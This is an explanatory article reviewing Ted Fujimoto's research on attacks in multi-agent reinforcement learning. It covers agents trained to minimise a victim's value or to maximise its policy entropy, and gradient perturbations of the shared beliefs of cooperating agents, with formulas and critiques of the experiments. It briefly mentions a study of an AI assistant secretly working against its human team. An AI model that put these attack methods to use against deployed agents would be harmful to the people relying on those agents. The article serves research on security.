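# Ted Fujimoto on antagonistic behavior and safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning

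## Who Ted Fujimoto is and what he means by antagonistic behavior

Ted Fujimoto is a research scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Washington State. He studies how a person could train one learning program to harm another, and what this means for deployed systems. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most of his work on this subject concerns multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs act in the same environment and affect one another.

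According to PNNL, Fujimoto does most of his AI research as a data scientist on the laboratory's Scalable Analytics team. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in computer and information technology from the University of Pennsylvania. His interests include AI safety and security, AI policy, and AI's impact on US critical infrastructure. He is not Scott Fujimoto, who developed batch-constrained Q-learning, an algorithm Ted Fujimoto cites.

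His papers on attackers are mostly workshop papers, presented at the smaller meetings attached to the big machine-learning conferences. The earliest, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), by Dowling, Fujimoto and Hodas, is a plan for an experiment. Chase Dowling presented it at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop. Fujimoto, Doster and three other PNNL colleagues then wrote two more. They presented *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) at the AAAI-21 Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Games in February, and *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) at a NeurIPS 2021 workshop on learning in the presence of strategic behavior.

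The entry *Ted Fujimoto* in the computer science bibliography dblp also lists *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a 2021 preprint with Arthur Paul Pedersen, and *AdverSAR*, a 2022 preprint on search and rescue. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, by Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, appeared at an ICML 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning. ML Anthology's entry *Fujimoto, Ted* lists *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, which is about testing agents under changed conditions, as a NeurIPS 2023 workshop paper.

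### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever makes the decisions. One example is a program that plays Breakthrough, one of the board games in Fujimoto's experiments. Each player starts with two rows of pieces, which move forward one square at a time, and the first player to get a piece to the far side of the board wins. The state is the current position, and an action is a legal move. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, in this case 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The policy is often a probability distribution, so in a given position the agent might advance on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%.

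The reward in Breakthrough arrives only when the game is over, so the agent uses a value function to judge positions along the way. The value of a state, V(s), is the future reward that the agent expects from that state onward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is k moves away contributes γ^k to the value. With γ = 0.9, a certain win is worth 0.9 from one move away and 0.81 from two. A greedy agent always plays the move that it rates highest.

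A Markov game extends this picture to more than one player. The next state depends only on the present state and the players' actions in it. Fujimoto and colleagues write their two-player version as M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), P, R_ν). S is the set of states, A_α and A_ν are the actions open to the attacker α and the victim ν, P gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and R_ν is the victim's reward function. The attacker has no reward function because the environment gives it no reward.

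The team also freezes the victim's policy while the attacker trains. This makes the victim part of the attacker's environment, like the rules of the game, so the attacker can use ordinary algorithms designed for a single learner.

### What earlier attackers knew

Early research on attacking these agents focused on their inputs. In 2017, for example, Sandy Huang and colleagues showed that small changes to the images an agent receives could ruin its play. But an outsider usually cannot alter a victim's camera feed. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) described a more plausible threat, which Gleave had studied with five co-authors. The attacker controls only its own body in an environment it shares with the victim, so it can influence what the victim observes only by moving around.

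In the study, simulated robots played simple sports against each other. The attackers learned to beat well-trained victims without becoming good at the sport. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a later write-up of this kind of attack, describes a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which the victim must cross a line. The attacker falls to the ground and moves seemingly at random, without obstructing the victim, and wins 71% of the games. In a penalty-kick game the attacker wins 81%, often because the victim doesn't kick the ball before time runs out.

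The attack seems to work because the attacker's particular movements confuse the victim's policy. When Gleave's team hid the attacker's position from the victim, the attack no longer worked. The Safe RL Team also found that victims coped with opponents that moved at random or lay still, which suggests that they weren't simply bad at handling an opponent that does nothing useful. More recent work on such attacks includes *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns open systems with many parties.

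These attackers had an important advantage because they could access the game's rewards. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, so an attacker that receives −R_ν can tell from its own reward exactly how the victim is doing. Fujimoto does not assume that attackers have this access. Someone watching a self-driving car or an automated trader can record what it does, but may not know what rewards its developers gave it. Fujimoto and colleagues also rule out tampering with the victim's observations or rewards, both of which earlier work had allowed.

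### The 2020 proposal

Fujimoto's first project with antagonists still relied on the victim's objective. Dowling and colleagues defined an antagonistic agent as one with its own set of actions and an objective equal to the negative of its victim's. They wanted to know whether a group of learning agents settles down when it includes such an agent. Every agent in their setting learns by gradient steps, repeatedly nudging its policy in the direction that most improves its own reward. Earlier game theory could describe when this process settles, cycles or diverges in games without changing states. Dowling and colleagues proposed extending this analysis to Markov games, in which states change.

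A small example shows why an antagonist might matter. Suppose a victim chooses a number x and receives reward xy, where y is the number its antagonist chooses. The antagonist receives −xy. The victim improves its reward by moving x in the direction of y, and the antagonist improves its own by moving y in the direction of −x. In the limit of very small steps, the pair (x, y) travels around a circle forever, so neither player makes lasting progress. The Jacobian, the matrix of how each player's gradient changes with the two choices, has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues, which together make up its spectrum, are i and −i, and imaginary eigenvalues like these correspond to rotation. The players would have moved toward a resting point if the eigenvalues were real and negative, and away from it if they were real and positive.

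Dowling and colleagues hypothesized that the spectrum of this matrix also governs convergence when the game has states. They planned to test this with five agents, chosen to include every type of pairing they wanted to study: antagonist with victim, victim with victim, victim with neutral agent, and neutral with neutral. The rewards would be polynomials of degree 2, such as xy, because the weights in such a polynomial determine the spectrum. The team would vary the spectrum, how strongly the agents' actions changed the state, and the information each agent had about the others' actions (none, a noisy estimate, or the exact values).

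*Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* was a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan reviewers accept before anyone runs it, so that even a negative result gets published. In December 2020 its web page listed the results as forthcoming in PMLR, a series of machine-learning proceedings. No results paper seems to have followed, and the dblp bibliography lists none under Fujimoto's name. The hypothesis therefore remains unconfirmed, and the proposal is useful mainly for showing where the idea of an antagonist started.

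### Minimizing the victim's value

In *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and colleagues describe "purely antagonistic behavior" as behavior whose objective is to minimize the victim's value over time rather than to maximize reward from the game. The idea has kept this form since. In their scenario, an "antagonistic human architect" who cannot see the environment's reward function sets out to build an agent that interferes with a well-trained victim, so the antagonist does not need to arise by itself.

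The team compared a purely antagonistic agent with a well-trained victim that had learned directly from the game's rewards. They concluded that someone looking for vulnerabilities does not need direct access to those rewards, and that antagonistic behavior can be measured separately from wins and losses. Their evidence is hard to judge because the organizers announced in AAAI's call for papers (*CFP*, 2020) that accepted papers would not be archival, and PNNL's publication page has only an abstract, without scores or the names of the games.

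The later *Reward-Free Attacks* paper does include the formula. There Fujimoto and colleagues define an "antagonistic value agent" by the reward

R(s_t) = −V_victim(s_{t+1}).

When the attacker acts in state s_t and the game moves to state s_{t+1}, the attacker's reward is the negative of the value that the victim assigns to s_{t+1}. If that value is 0.8, the attacker gets −0.8, and if it is −0.5 because the victim is in a bad position, the attacker gets 0.5. Training then proceeds as usual, and the attacker learns to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards.

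This differs from trying to win in two ways. An agent that learns from wins and losses gets no signal until the game ends, whereas the antagonist gets one after every move. The two goals can also favor different moves. Suppose the attacker could either win at once, which would bring the victim's value to −1 and give the attacker a reward of 1, or hold the victim in a position worth −0.5 for three moves. With γ = 0.9, the second option gives a discounted reward of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405, or about 1.36. A pure antagonist would therefore delay the win, and it might earn a high reward without ever winning.

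This definition fits oddly with Fujimoto's aim of doing without the reward, because the attacker has to read the victim's value function, which contains a lot of information about rewards. When the victim plays greedily in a deterministic game and its values are exact, V(s_t) = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward for that step. Anyone who knows γ and the two values can solve for r_t. Real value functions are only approximate, so the recovered rewards would be too, but an architect with this access would still know a good deal about the rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the agent a type of "cheater". In that paper, they use it as a point of comparison for an attacker that only watches the victim's actions and tries to make them less predictable.

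### From value to game length

If an attacker's success does not depend on winning, the researchers need some other way to see it. Fujimoto and colleagues propose counting moves, and offer a theorem to explain why that makes sense. It concerns a finite, turn-based, zero-sum, deterministic game with no rewards before the end. Assume that the victim has the optimal value function V*, plays greedily by it, and wins. Then the number of moves left in state s is

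n = log_γ V*(s).

The proof works backward from the end of the game. The winning position has a value of 1. One move earlier there has been no reward yet, so the value is γ × 1, or γ. If the value with i moves left is γ^i, then with one more move left it is γ × γ^i, or γ^(i+1). The value with n moves left is therefore γ^n, and taking the logarithm to base γ gives the theorem.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a value of 0.349 means that the victim is 10 moves from winning, and a value of 0.122 means it is 20 moves away. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.349 would put the win about 105 moves away.

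The theorem links the victim's value, which is hidden, to the number of moves, which anyone can count. The team treats extra moves as a negative side effect, a term from AI safety for unintended harm, reasoning that an expert player wants to win as quickly as possible. They note that this may not work for Go, where an artificial player might keep playing until it has used every available move.

The theorem also assumes that the victim goes on to win. If the victim is going to lose, the same backward argument gives a value of −γ^n, so a longer game makes the victim better off instead of worse off. A loss 10 moves away is worth −0.349, for example, while a loss 20 moves away is worth −0.122. The average number of moves is therefore hard to interpret without the win rate, and the paper reports both.

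The assumption that the victim plays optimally is a bigger problem. If V* is optimal against every opponent, a victim with a value of 0.349 can force a win within 10 moves. The attacker cannot lower the value further and can at most avoid speeding up its own defeat. This is easy to miss because the proof follows the victim's greedy choices and does not treat the opponent's replies separately. An attacker can lower the value mid-game only if the victim makes mistakes, and the theorem does not cover victims that do.

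The victims in the experiments do make mistakes. They are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how good each move is. Fujimoto and colleagues trained them over 500,000 games against opponents that moved at random, and the victims won around 95% to 99% of games against such opponents. The team also tried self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against itself, but none of the resulting agents could win consistently. A value of 0.349 from one of these networks is therefore an estimate learned against very weak opponents, and a capable attacker may lead the game into positions where the estimate is badly wrong.

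So the theorem gives a reason to expect longer games when an attack is working, but it does not establish that a longer game in these experiments reflects a lower value. One could check by converting the network's value at each position in a game the victim won to a number of moves, and comparing that with the number actually played. The paper's results are win rates and average game lengths, and don't include this comparison.

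## Experiments with attackers that never see the victim's reward

Unlike the antagonistic value agent, the main attacker in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* needs only a record of the victim's actions. Fujimoto and colleagues call an attack reward-free if the attacker learns it without the environment's rewards and it either lowers the victim's expected reward or increases negative side effects. They train the attacker to make the victim less certain about what to do.

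### Uncertainty as a target

Victim entropy measures how evenly the victim's policy spreads probability over its possible actions. If p_i is the probability of action i, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

and the Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is

H_0.5 = 2 log Σ √p_i.

Shannon and Rényi entropy are both zero when the victim is certain to take one action, and both reach their maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally likely. If a victim has four moves with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its Shannon entropy is about 0.17 and its Rényi entropy about 0.50, using natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. If it chooses uniformly among the four, both entropies are about 1.39. The Rényi entropy is higher in the first case because taking square roots of the probabilities gives rare actions more weight.

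The entropy attacker's reward in each state is the victim's entropy in that state. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that a policy that chooses uniformly at random in every state is useless in most settings. For example, a self-driving car surrounded by people should not be equally likely to stop and to go. As a board game nears its end, fewer moves keep a player on the shortest path to a win, so a victim about to win should have low entropy. An attacker that keeps the victim's entropy high could therefore steer the game away from such positions.

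The team points out that the argument fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time, which gives the highest possible entropy. High entropy can also mean that the victim is doing well. A player with two moves that would each win immediately has no reason to prefer either, so its entropy could be 0.69 just before it wins. Whether uncertainty harms a victim therefore depends on the environment.

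### Board games with access to the victim's policy

The team first let the attacker read the victim's policy directly, to see what maximizing entropy would do under ideal conditions. They used the games Breakthrough and Havannah. In Havannah, players place stones on a hexagonal board and try to complete a ring or connect certain corners or sides. In each game, the team trained ten attackers of each type against the same victim, one of the networks that had learned by playing random opponents. For comparison, they trained normal agents on the game's rewards, and "move maximizing" agents whose reward was the number of moves they had made.

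Every 500 games, the team tested each attacker in about 100 games. Both sides always played their top-rated move in these tests, so every game from the opening position would have been the same. To vary the games, the team had a random player make the first five to ten moves against the victim before the attacker took over. Starting from the positions this player left probably lowered all the attackers' win rates.

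| Attacker's reward | Breakthrough: wins | Breakthrough: moves per game | Havannah: wins | Havannah: moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game result | about 0% | about 21 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Negative of victim's value | 40 ± 15% | 90 ± 5 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Number of moves | just under 20 ± 10% | slightly over 90 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Victim entropy | about 0% | rose during training | 50 ± 10% | 64 ± 2 |

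In Breakthrough, the normal agents almost never won, while the agents that could read the victim's value won about 40% of the time. The entropy attackers also almost never won, but all ten learned to make the games longer. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this the closest thing in their results to purely antagonistic behavior, although the delay was the only harm to the victim.

The entropy attackers did the opposite in Havannah, where they won slightly more often than the others and in shorter games. The difference in wins is small compared with the variation between attackers, but games were shorter for every entropy attacker. This is evidence against using game length as a general measure of harm, since by that measure the attackers that won most often would look the least harmful. The team suggests that the Havannah victim was easier to subvert because the game is harder and the victim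 had learned it less well.

The way the team calculated entropy makes these results harder to interpret. A deep Q-network gives each move a score, not a probability, so the team used the softmax function, which makes each move's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Exact scores in these games lie between −1 and 1, so no move can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another. Suppose the victim has 20 moves, and one wins at once while the others lose at once. Softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 28%, and the Rényi entropy is 2.88, close to the maximum of 3.00 for 20 equally good moves. With 40 equally good moves, it would be 3.69.

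If the networks' scores stayed near this range, victim entropy mostly measured how many moves the victim had available, and an attacker could raise it by leaving the victim's pieces on the board. High entropy also did not make the victim play erratically in the tests, because the victim always chose its top-rated move.

### Cooperative navigation

The team also tested the attack on a group in cooperative navigation, where three simulated agents lose reward for being far from landmarks and for colliding with each other. They trained one group normally for two million time steps. They trained two more groups in which one agent was an attacker, rewarded in one group for lowering a particular teammate's value and in the other for raising that teammate's entropy. In each test, three normal agents ran for 500 steps, and then the team replaced one of them with an attacker for another 500. They ran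 the experiment ten times with each type of attacker and ten times without a replacement.

With the antagonistic value agent, the group's rewards fell, then leveled off around −14, give or take 5. With the entropy attacker, they kept falling until the end and varied more and more, and plotting them required a vertical axis that reached down to −1000. Fujimoto and colleagues call this result surprising and say it is unclear why victim entropy was so effective.

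Collisions probably can't account for such a long fall, because three agents can form only three colliding pairs at a time. Some agent must have kept moving away from the landmarks. If it was the attacker, and the group's rewards included the attacker's own distance, the attacker could have lowered them without affecting its teammates. The pseudocode by Fujimoto and colleagues gives a reason to suspect this, because it calculates the victim's entropy from the attacker's observations instead of the victim's. An attacker trained this way could earn reward by going somewhere that would make the victim's network choose actions with high entropy, even if the victim were somewhere else and behaving normally.

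The experiment also lacks a comparison with a replacement that isn't trying to do harm. Losing a competent teammate lowers performance by itself. In tests with cooperating agents, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that making one agent act at random could severely increase the failure rate. A randomly acting replacement in the navigation task would show how much of the fall was due to the attacker's training.

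### Learning from observed actions alone

To train the attacker without access to the victim's policy, Fujimoto and colleagues split the training into three stages. In the first, exploration, the attacker plays against the victim and receives the Rényi entropy of its own policy as a reward, so it learns to vary its moves. It then plays more games with this policy while the team records 100,000 steps of play and a million of the victim's actions. The team estimates the victim's policy by counting how often the victim took each action in each position.

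In the last stage, planning, the attacker learns offline, from the recorded data without playing more games. Its reward in each recorded position is the entropy of the victim's estimated policy. Positions the recorded games never reached have a reward of −1, which is meant to teach the attacker to avoid them.

The paper includes a theorem that an attacker moving at random can estimate the victim's entropy in every state it can reach. This is true if the attacker sees the victim act many times in each state. But the algorithm in the proof stops when successive estimates are close, and as written it can stop after a single visit to each state. An entropy estimate based on one observed action is always zero, so all the estimates could be wrong when the algorithm stops.

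For the planning stage, the team uses a guarantee from *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Given enough data from policies that explore the environment well, some planning algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, including the victim's recorded entropy. This guarantees an attacker that is nearly as good as possible at reaching states where that entropy is high, but not that the victim will be any worse off.

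The experiments don't meet the conditions of the guarantee either. Zhang and colleagues require exploration that maximizes entropy over pairs of states and actions, so that the agent visits as many combinations as possible. Fujimoto's attacker instead maximizes the entropy of its choice of action within each state. In a corridor of 20 states, for example, one action might move the agent forward and the other send it back to the start. An agent that picks between them at random has the highest possible action entropy in every state, but its chance of reaching the end in 19 moves is about one in 500,000. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For entropy of order 0.5, the number of games needed grows at least with the cube of the number of states, which is already a billion for 1,000 states, and Breakthrough has vastly more positions than that.

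### Results without access to the policy

The attacker that learned only from observed actions won nearly 100% of its games against the Breakthrough victim. Attackers that learned offline from the game's rewards won around 40%, give or take 20, and those that learned from random rewards won about 10%. In Havannah, all three types did about the same.

In Breakthrough, the entropy attacker won almost every game when it had to estimate the victim's policy, but almost none in the earlier experiment, where it could read the policy directly. Fujimoto and colleagues call this counterintuitive and say they have no clear explanation. They speculate that entropy is useful when rewards are sparse. The exploring policy won less than 1% of its games during recording, so the data had few wins to learn from, whereas victim entropy gives the attacker a signal throughout the game. They also suggest that this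 victim's value might have been low wherever its entropy was high. In Havannah, they think the victim had never really learned how to win and was guessing, which would make its actions less informative.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are much simpler than, say, a driving simulation with pedestrians, and that their experiments assume perfect information. They also note that there is little theory about how entropy affects several agents learning together. They claim only that an attacker can learn to subvert a victim by watching it, not that entropy is generally a better goal for an attacker than the environment's rewards.

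Later work supports the broader idea that attackers can succeed without seeing the victim's reward, though it measures harm more directly. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning*, the attacker's reward comes from visible damage to the victims and delays to their task. On four StarCraft II maps, these attackers reduced the victims' win rates from at least 95% to at most 10%.

### Was it the victim's uncertainty?

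The Breakthrough result could have several simpler explanations that don't involve the victim's uncertainty, but Fujimoto and colleagues don't test any of them. One is that entropy is never negative, so the attacker can collect more of it by making the game last longer. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues describe this problem in programs that learn by imitation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). If every step earns a positive reward and the end of the task earns nothing, an agent learns to keep going regardless of what the reward was supposed to measure.

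In Breakthrough, an agent trained only to prolong the game may end up winning. Pieces never move backward and draws are impossible, so an attacker that keeps stopping the victim from winning must eventually win. The move-maximizing agents won nearly 20% of their games this way, although they received no reward for winning. This explanation works less well for Havannah, where the entropy attackers with access to the policy made the games shorter.

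The comparison with random rewards doesn't rule this out, because those rewards were −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they averaged zero and gave no incentive to prolong the game. The attackers also used different discount factors, 0.5 for victim entropy and 0.9 for game rewards and random rewards. At 0.5, a reward ten moves away keeps only 0.1% of its value, so the entropy attacker's return depended almost entirely on the next few moves. That would weaken its incentive to prolong the game, but it would still have an incentive to block a victim about to win.

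The −1 penalty for unrecorded positions could matter too. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents offline on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true ones. Many of these agents performed well anyway. Offline algorithms often penalize actions that lead outside the recorded data, and staying inside it can be enough to perform well if the data mostly contains sensible behavior. The Breakthrough data contained few wins, but the games had grown longer during exploration, so the data may have contained a lot of successful defense. The pseudocode includes the penalty for only one of the three rewards, the entropy reward. It's unclear how often the penalty applied, since the attacker learned only from recorded moves.

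How the victim chose its moves during recording also matters, but the paper doesn't specify this. If the victim always played its top-rated move, its recorded entropy was zero everywhere, and the attacker learned only from the difference between recorded and unrecorded positions. The paper does describe the agents as ε-greedy, meaning they play a random move with a small probability ε and their top-rated move otherwise. The entropy of such a victim depends only on ε and the number of legal moves, not on how strongly the victim prefers its top-rated move.

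Even if the victim drew its moves from the softmax probabilities, a million observations would probably be too few to measure its uncertainty in most positions. The recorded entropy of a position seen k times can't exceed log k, which is zero for a position seen once. Most positions after the opening probably came up only a few times, so their recorded entropies would be low however uncertain the victim was.

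Control experiments could separate these causes. The team could train another attacker on the same recorded games, with the same discount factor and the same −1 penalty, but give it an identical positive reward in every recorded position. If that attacker also won nearly every game, victim entropy would not be needed to explain the result. Setting the reward to zero instead would isolate the effect of the penalty. The team could also shuffle the recorded entropies among the positions, which would keep the size of the rewards but break their connection to the victim. If the original attacker did better than all of these, it must have learned something from the entropies. A last attacker, rewarded with the logarithm of the number of legal moves, would show whether the original had learned from the victim's uncertainty or just from how many moves the victim had. Li and colleagues recommend routinely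 training with wrong rewards when evaluating offline algorithms, for much the same reason.

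## Attacks on agents trained to cooperate

In the navigation task, Fujimoto's team harmed a cooperating group by replacing one of its members. In *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021), Fujimoto and Pedersen, a computer scientist at the City College of New York, instead leave the members in place and attack the information they use to coordinate. They argue that methods that help agents learn to cooperate faster also give an attacker more to exploit. The 2022 revision is marked as a preliminary draft of ongoing research, not to be cited without permission, so its findings are provisional.

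### Cooperative AI and obfuscation

Cooperative AI is research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. The organizers of Cooperative AI (2021), the field's second workshop, divided the work into giving AI systems incentives to cooperate and getting them to coordinate once they have those incentives. For example, drivers all want to avoid a crash but still have to agree on which side of the road to use. According to Fujimoto and Pedersen, one reason for this research is that agents trained with single-agent methods often behave selfishly in groups.

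In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues described the field's open problems and warned that its methods could also lead to exclusion, collusion or coercion. Fujimoto and Pedersen add obfuscation, which they don't define but illustrate with a mediator that is selling something that becomes more valuable the longer negotiations stall. The mediator worsens the disagreement, but only as far as it can plausibly deny doing so.

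The mediator is a trusted participant with a hidden interest, whereas the attacker in the paper is an outsider who alters the inputs to the agents' neural networks. *Learning to Lie*, a 2025 workshop paper, comes closer to the mediator example. In that study, three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, and the people did not know that the assistant was working against them. The learned attacks damaged both human-AI teams and teams of language models.

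### Public beliefs in Trade Comm

Fujimoto and Pedersen report one experiment, which uses a two-player game called Trade Comm. Each player privately receives one of 12 items at random. Player 1 makes one of 12 possible utterances to player 2, and player 2 then makes one to player 1. Each player then privately requests one of the 144 possible trades. If both ask to swap the two items they hold, both receive a reward of 1. Otherwise both receive 0.

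The utterances have no meaning at first, so the players have to develop a code. Because there are as many utterances as items, a perfect code is possible, and players with one can trade successfully every time. Players who only guessed each other's items would both be right in one game out of 144.

The players in the experiment learn with an algorithm called cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), which Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, developed for games like this. CAPI relies on public beliefs. A public belief is the probability distribution over the players' private information that follows from what everyone has seen. Before anyone speaks, it gives each of player 1's possible items a probability of 1/12. Both players know the rule, or prescription, that determines what player 1 would say for each item.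 When they hear utterance u, they can update the belief with Bayes' rule:

P(item | u) = P(u | item) P(item) / P(u).

If the prescription assigns utterance 5 only to items 1, 2 and 3, hearing that utterance gives each of those items a probability of 1/3 and rules out the rest. If it assigns utterance 5 to a single item, that item's probability rises to 1.

Both players see the same public events, so each can run a copy of the same imaginary coordinator, which has access to the public belief but not the items. The coordinator rates many possible prescriptions, each by its expected immediate reward plus the estimated value of the resulting belief, and chooses the best.

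Sokota and colleagues found that CAPI learned an optimal policy in 30 of 32 runs of 2,000 episodes each. Five methods that don't use public beliefs never learned one, even with 24 hours of training and up to 100 million episodes. CAPI plays out every possible branch of the game in each episode, so the episode counts aren't directly comparable, but public beliefs clearly made a large difference.

The beliefs give an attacker another target. Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that someone who can alter them can still mislead the whole group, even if a designer has protected the players' observations.

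### What happened when the beliefs changed

To alter the beliefs, Fujimoto and Pedersen used the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed for fooling image classifiers. It replaces an input x with

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the network's loss, a measure of how badly it is doing. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each number in the input would raise or lower the loss. The method then moves every number by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters, so this attacker needs complete access to the victims.

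The pair trained one set of groups normally and three other sets with altered beliefs, at strengths ε of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using five random seeds for each. They counted a group as having reached the optimal policy if its expected reward was above 0.99.

After about 1,000 episodes, halfway through training, the normal groups met this standard almost every time. The groups with altered beliefs met it much less often, and their average reward did not converge to the optimum. Even the weakest attack made a statistically significant difference. The attacks at 0.5 and 0.7 reduced the frequency of optimal play by similar amounts, although average rewards differed.

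These shifts are large for numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the public belief gives player 1's true item a probability of 1 and the others 0. A shift of 0.5 can move them all to 0.5, making the true item indistinguishable from the false ones. A shift of 0.7 can make every false item look more likely than the true one. The network also receives the utterances, coded as zeros and ones, and might work out the item from those. But if the attack shifts these too, it can erase or reverse the differences between them in the same way.

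Even at 0.3, the altered numbers can't be a set of probabilities. At most three of 12 probabilities can be 0.3 or more, because they add up to 1. If the attack moves all 12 by 0.3, it must either push some below zero or raise the total to at least 2.8. The paper mentions no step that turns the altered numbers back into probabilities. Without one, an attack on a real system could fail a simple check that the numbers are valid probabilities.

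The experiment also lacks a comparison with random changes of the same size. Randomly shifting every belief up or down by 0.3 might also slow learning, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from choosing the worst direction.

Fujimoto and Pedersen's attack takes place during training, when a developer could see that the group wasn't learning, but they worry about cooperative systems that train well and then fail in use, such as self-driving vehicles that coordinate with each other. They did not train a group normally and then alter its beliefs, and they do not report whether the attacked groups would have played well once the alterations stopped.

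### Biasing an average

The paper gives arguments but no experiments for its other two attacks. One targets mean-field methods, which researchers use when a group is too large for each agent to track all the others. Each agent learns from its own observation and the average over the group. Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that an attacker could bias this average with many changes, each too small to notice.

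If an attacker shifts the observations of n out of N agents by ε in the same direction, the mean observation moves by nε/N. With 100 agents, shifting one agent's observation by 0.01 moves the mean by only 0.0001, while shifting all 100 moves it by 0.01. If the 100 shifts were uncoordinated, with random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the mean would typically move by about 0.001.

Even perfect coordination can't move the mean further than the largest individual shift, so averaging does not amplify the attack. But it does spread the attack, because every agent uses the mean, so altering some agents' observations misleads the rest slightly. Whether this does any harm depends on how strongly the agents react to small changes in the mean, which the argument doesn't address.

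An attacker could also target the average action, meaning the share of agents that choose each option. Fujimoto and Pedersen suggest pushing these shares toward equality because they assume a cooperating group behaves predictably in at least some states. This is close to the entropy attack and has a similar limitation, since a group that should divide itself evenly among several jobs would already have equal shares.

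In *RoMFAC*, Zhou and Liu (2022) attacked mean-field agents in a simulated battle between two teams of 64. The attacker knew the agents' parameters and shifted their observations by up to 0.075, using a version of the gradient method that takes ten steps instead of one.

| Agents attacked | Games won | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 294 |
| 8 | 48% | 280 |
| 16 | 24% | 250 |
| 32 | 0% | 185 |
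| 64 | 0% | 102 |

The damage grew with the number of attacked agents, as Fujimoto and Pedersen predicted. But the team lost about 2 points of reward per attacked agent when 8 were attacked, and about 3 when 32 or 64 were. This roughly proportional loss could also occur if each attacked agent simply fought worse and the average had no effect. Zhou and Liu altered the agents' own observations, so their results can't separate the two effects. They also found that agents trained to resist such changes still earned a reward of about 308 with all 64 under attack, so using averages doesn't make the weakness unavoidable.

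In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied which agents an attacker should choose to take over completely. In a battle with 144 agents on the victims' side, taking over 18 at random left the team with a reward of 731, while choosing them by the best of their methods left it with 505. With 72 agents, the rewards were −1,809 and −2,838 respectively. Agents on the front line mattered more than those in the middle of the crowd. Much of the damage therefore depends on which agents are attacked, which a simple count like the n in nε/N does not include.

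### Pushing agents toward defection

The other untested attack concerns social dilemmas, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Both receive R if they cooperate and P if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5 meet all of these conditions. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and steady cooperation is better than taking turns exploiting each other, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. But a player still gains by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Fujimoto and Pedersen call the first temptation greed and the second fear.

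In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are policies that an agent follows over many steps, and the four payoffs are the values of those policies in each state. Researchers score each policy on a numerical measure of social behavior and classify it as cooperative if the score is below one threshold or defecting if the score is above another.

Fujimoto and Pedersen propose an attacker that learns to push its victims over the second threshold. It would change a victim's neural network policy by less than some limit δ. At the end of each episode, it would receive a reward of 1 if the victim had failed to cooperate and 0 if it had succeeded. They call this attack idealized because it requires access to the victim's internals. They also suggest making each agent more likely to perceive the others as defecting.

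A false perception could do lasting damage. Suppose two agents play the game above repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and each cooperates until it sees the other defect, then defects forever. If nothing goes wrong, each has a discounted return of 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Suppose instead that an attacker makes one agent see a defection that didn't happen. That agent defects, receiving 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a return of 14. Its partner receives 0 and then the same 1 per round, for a return of 9. Agents that forgave an occasional defection would lose much less, so the damage depends on how the victims respond to each other.

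This example also fits poorly with the paper's main claim. A sequential social dilemma is a kind of environment, not a method for learning to cooperate. Researchers use the thresholds to label policies, and an agent doesn't need them to choose an action. The attack would exploit a conflict of interest that existed before training.

### Attacks that need less access

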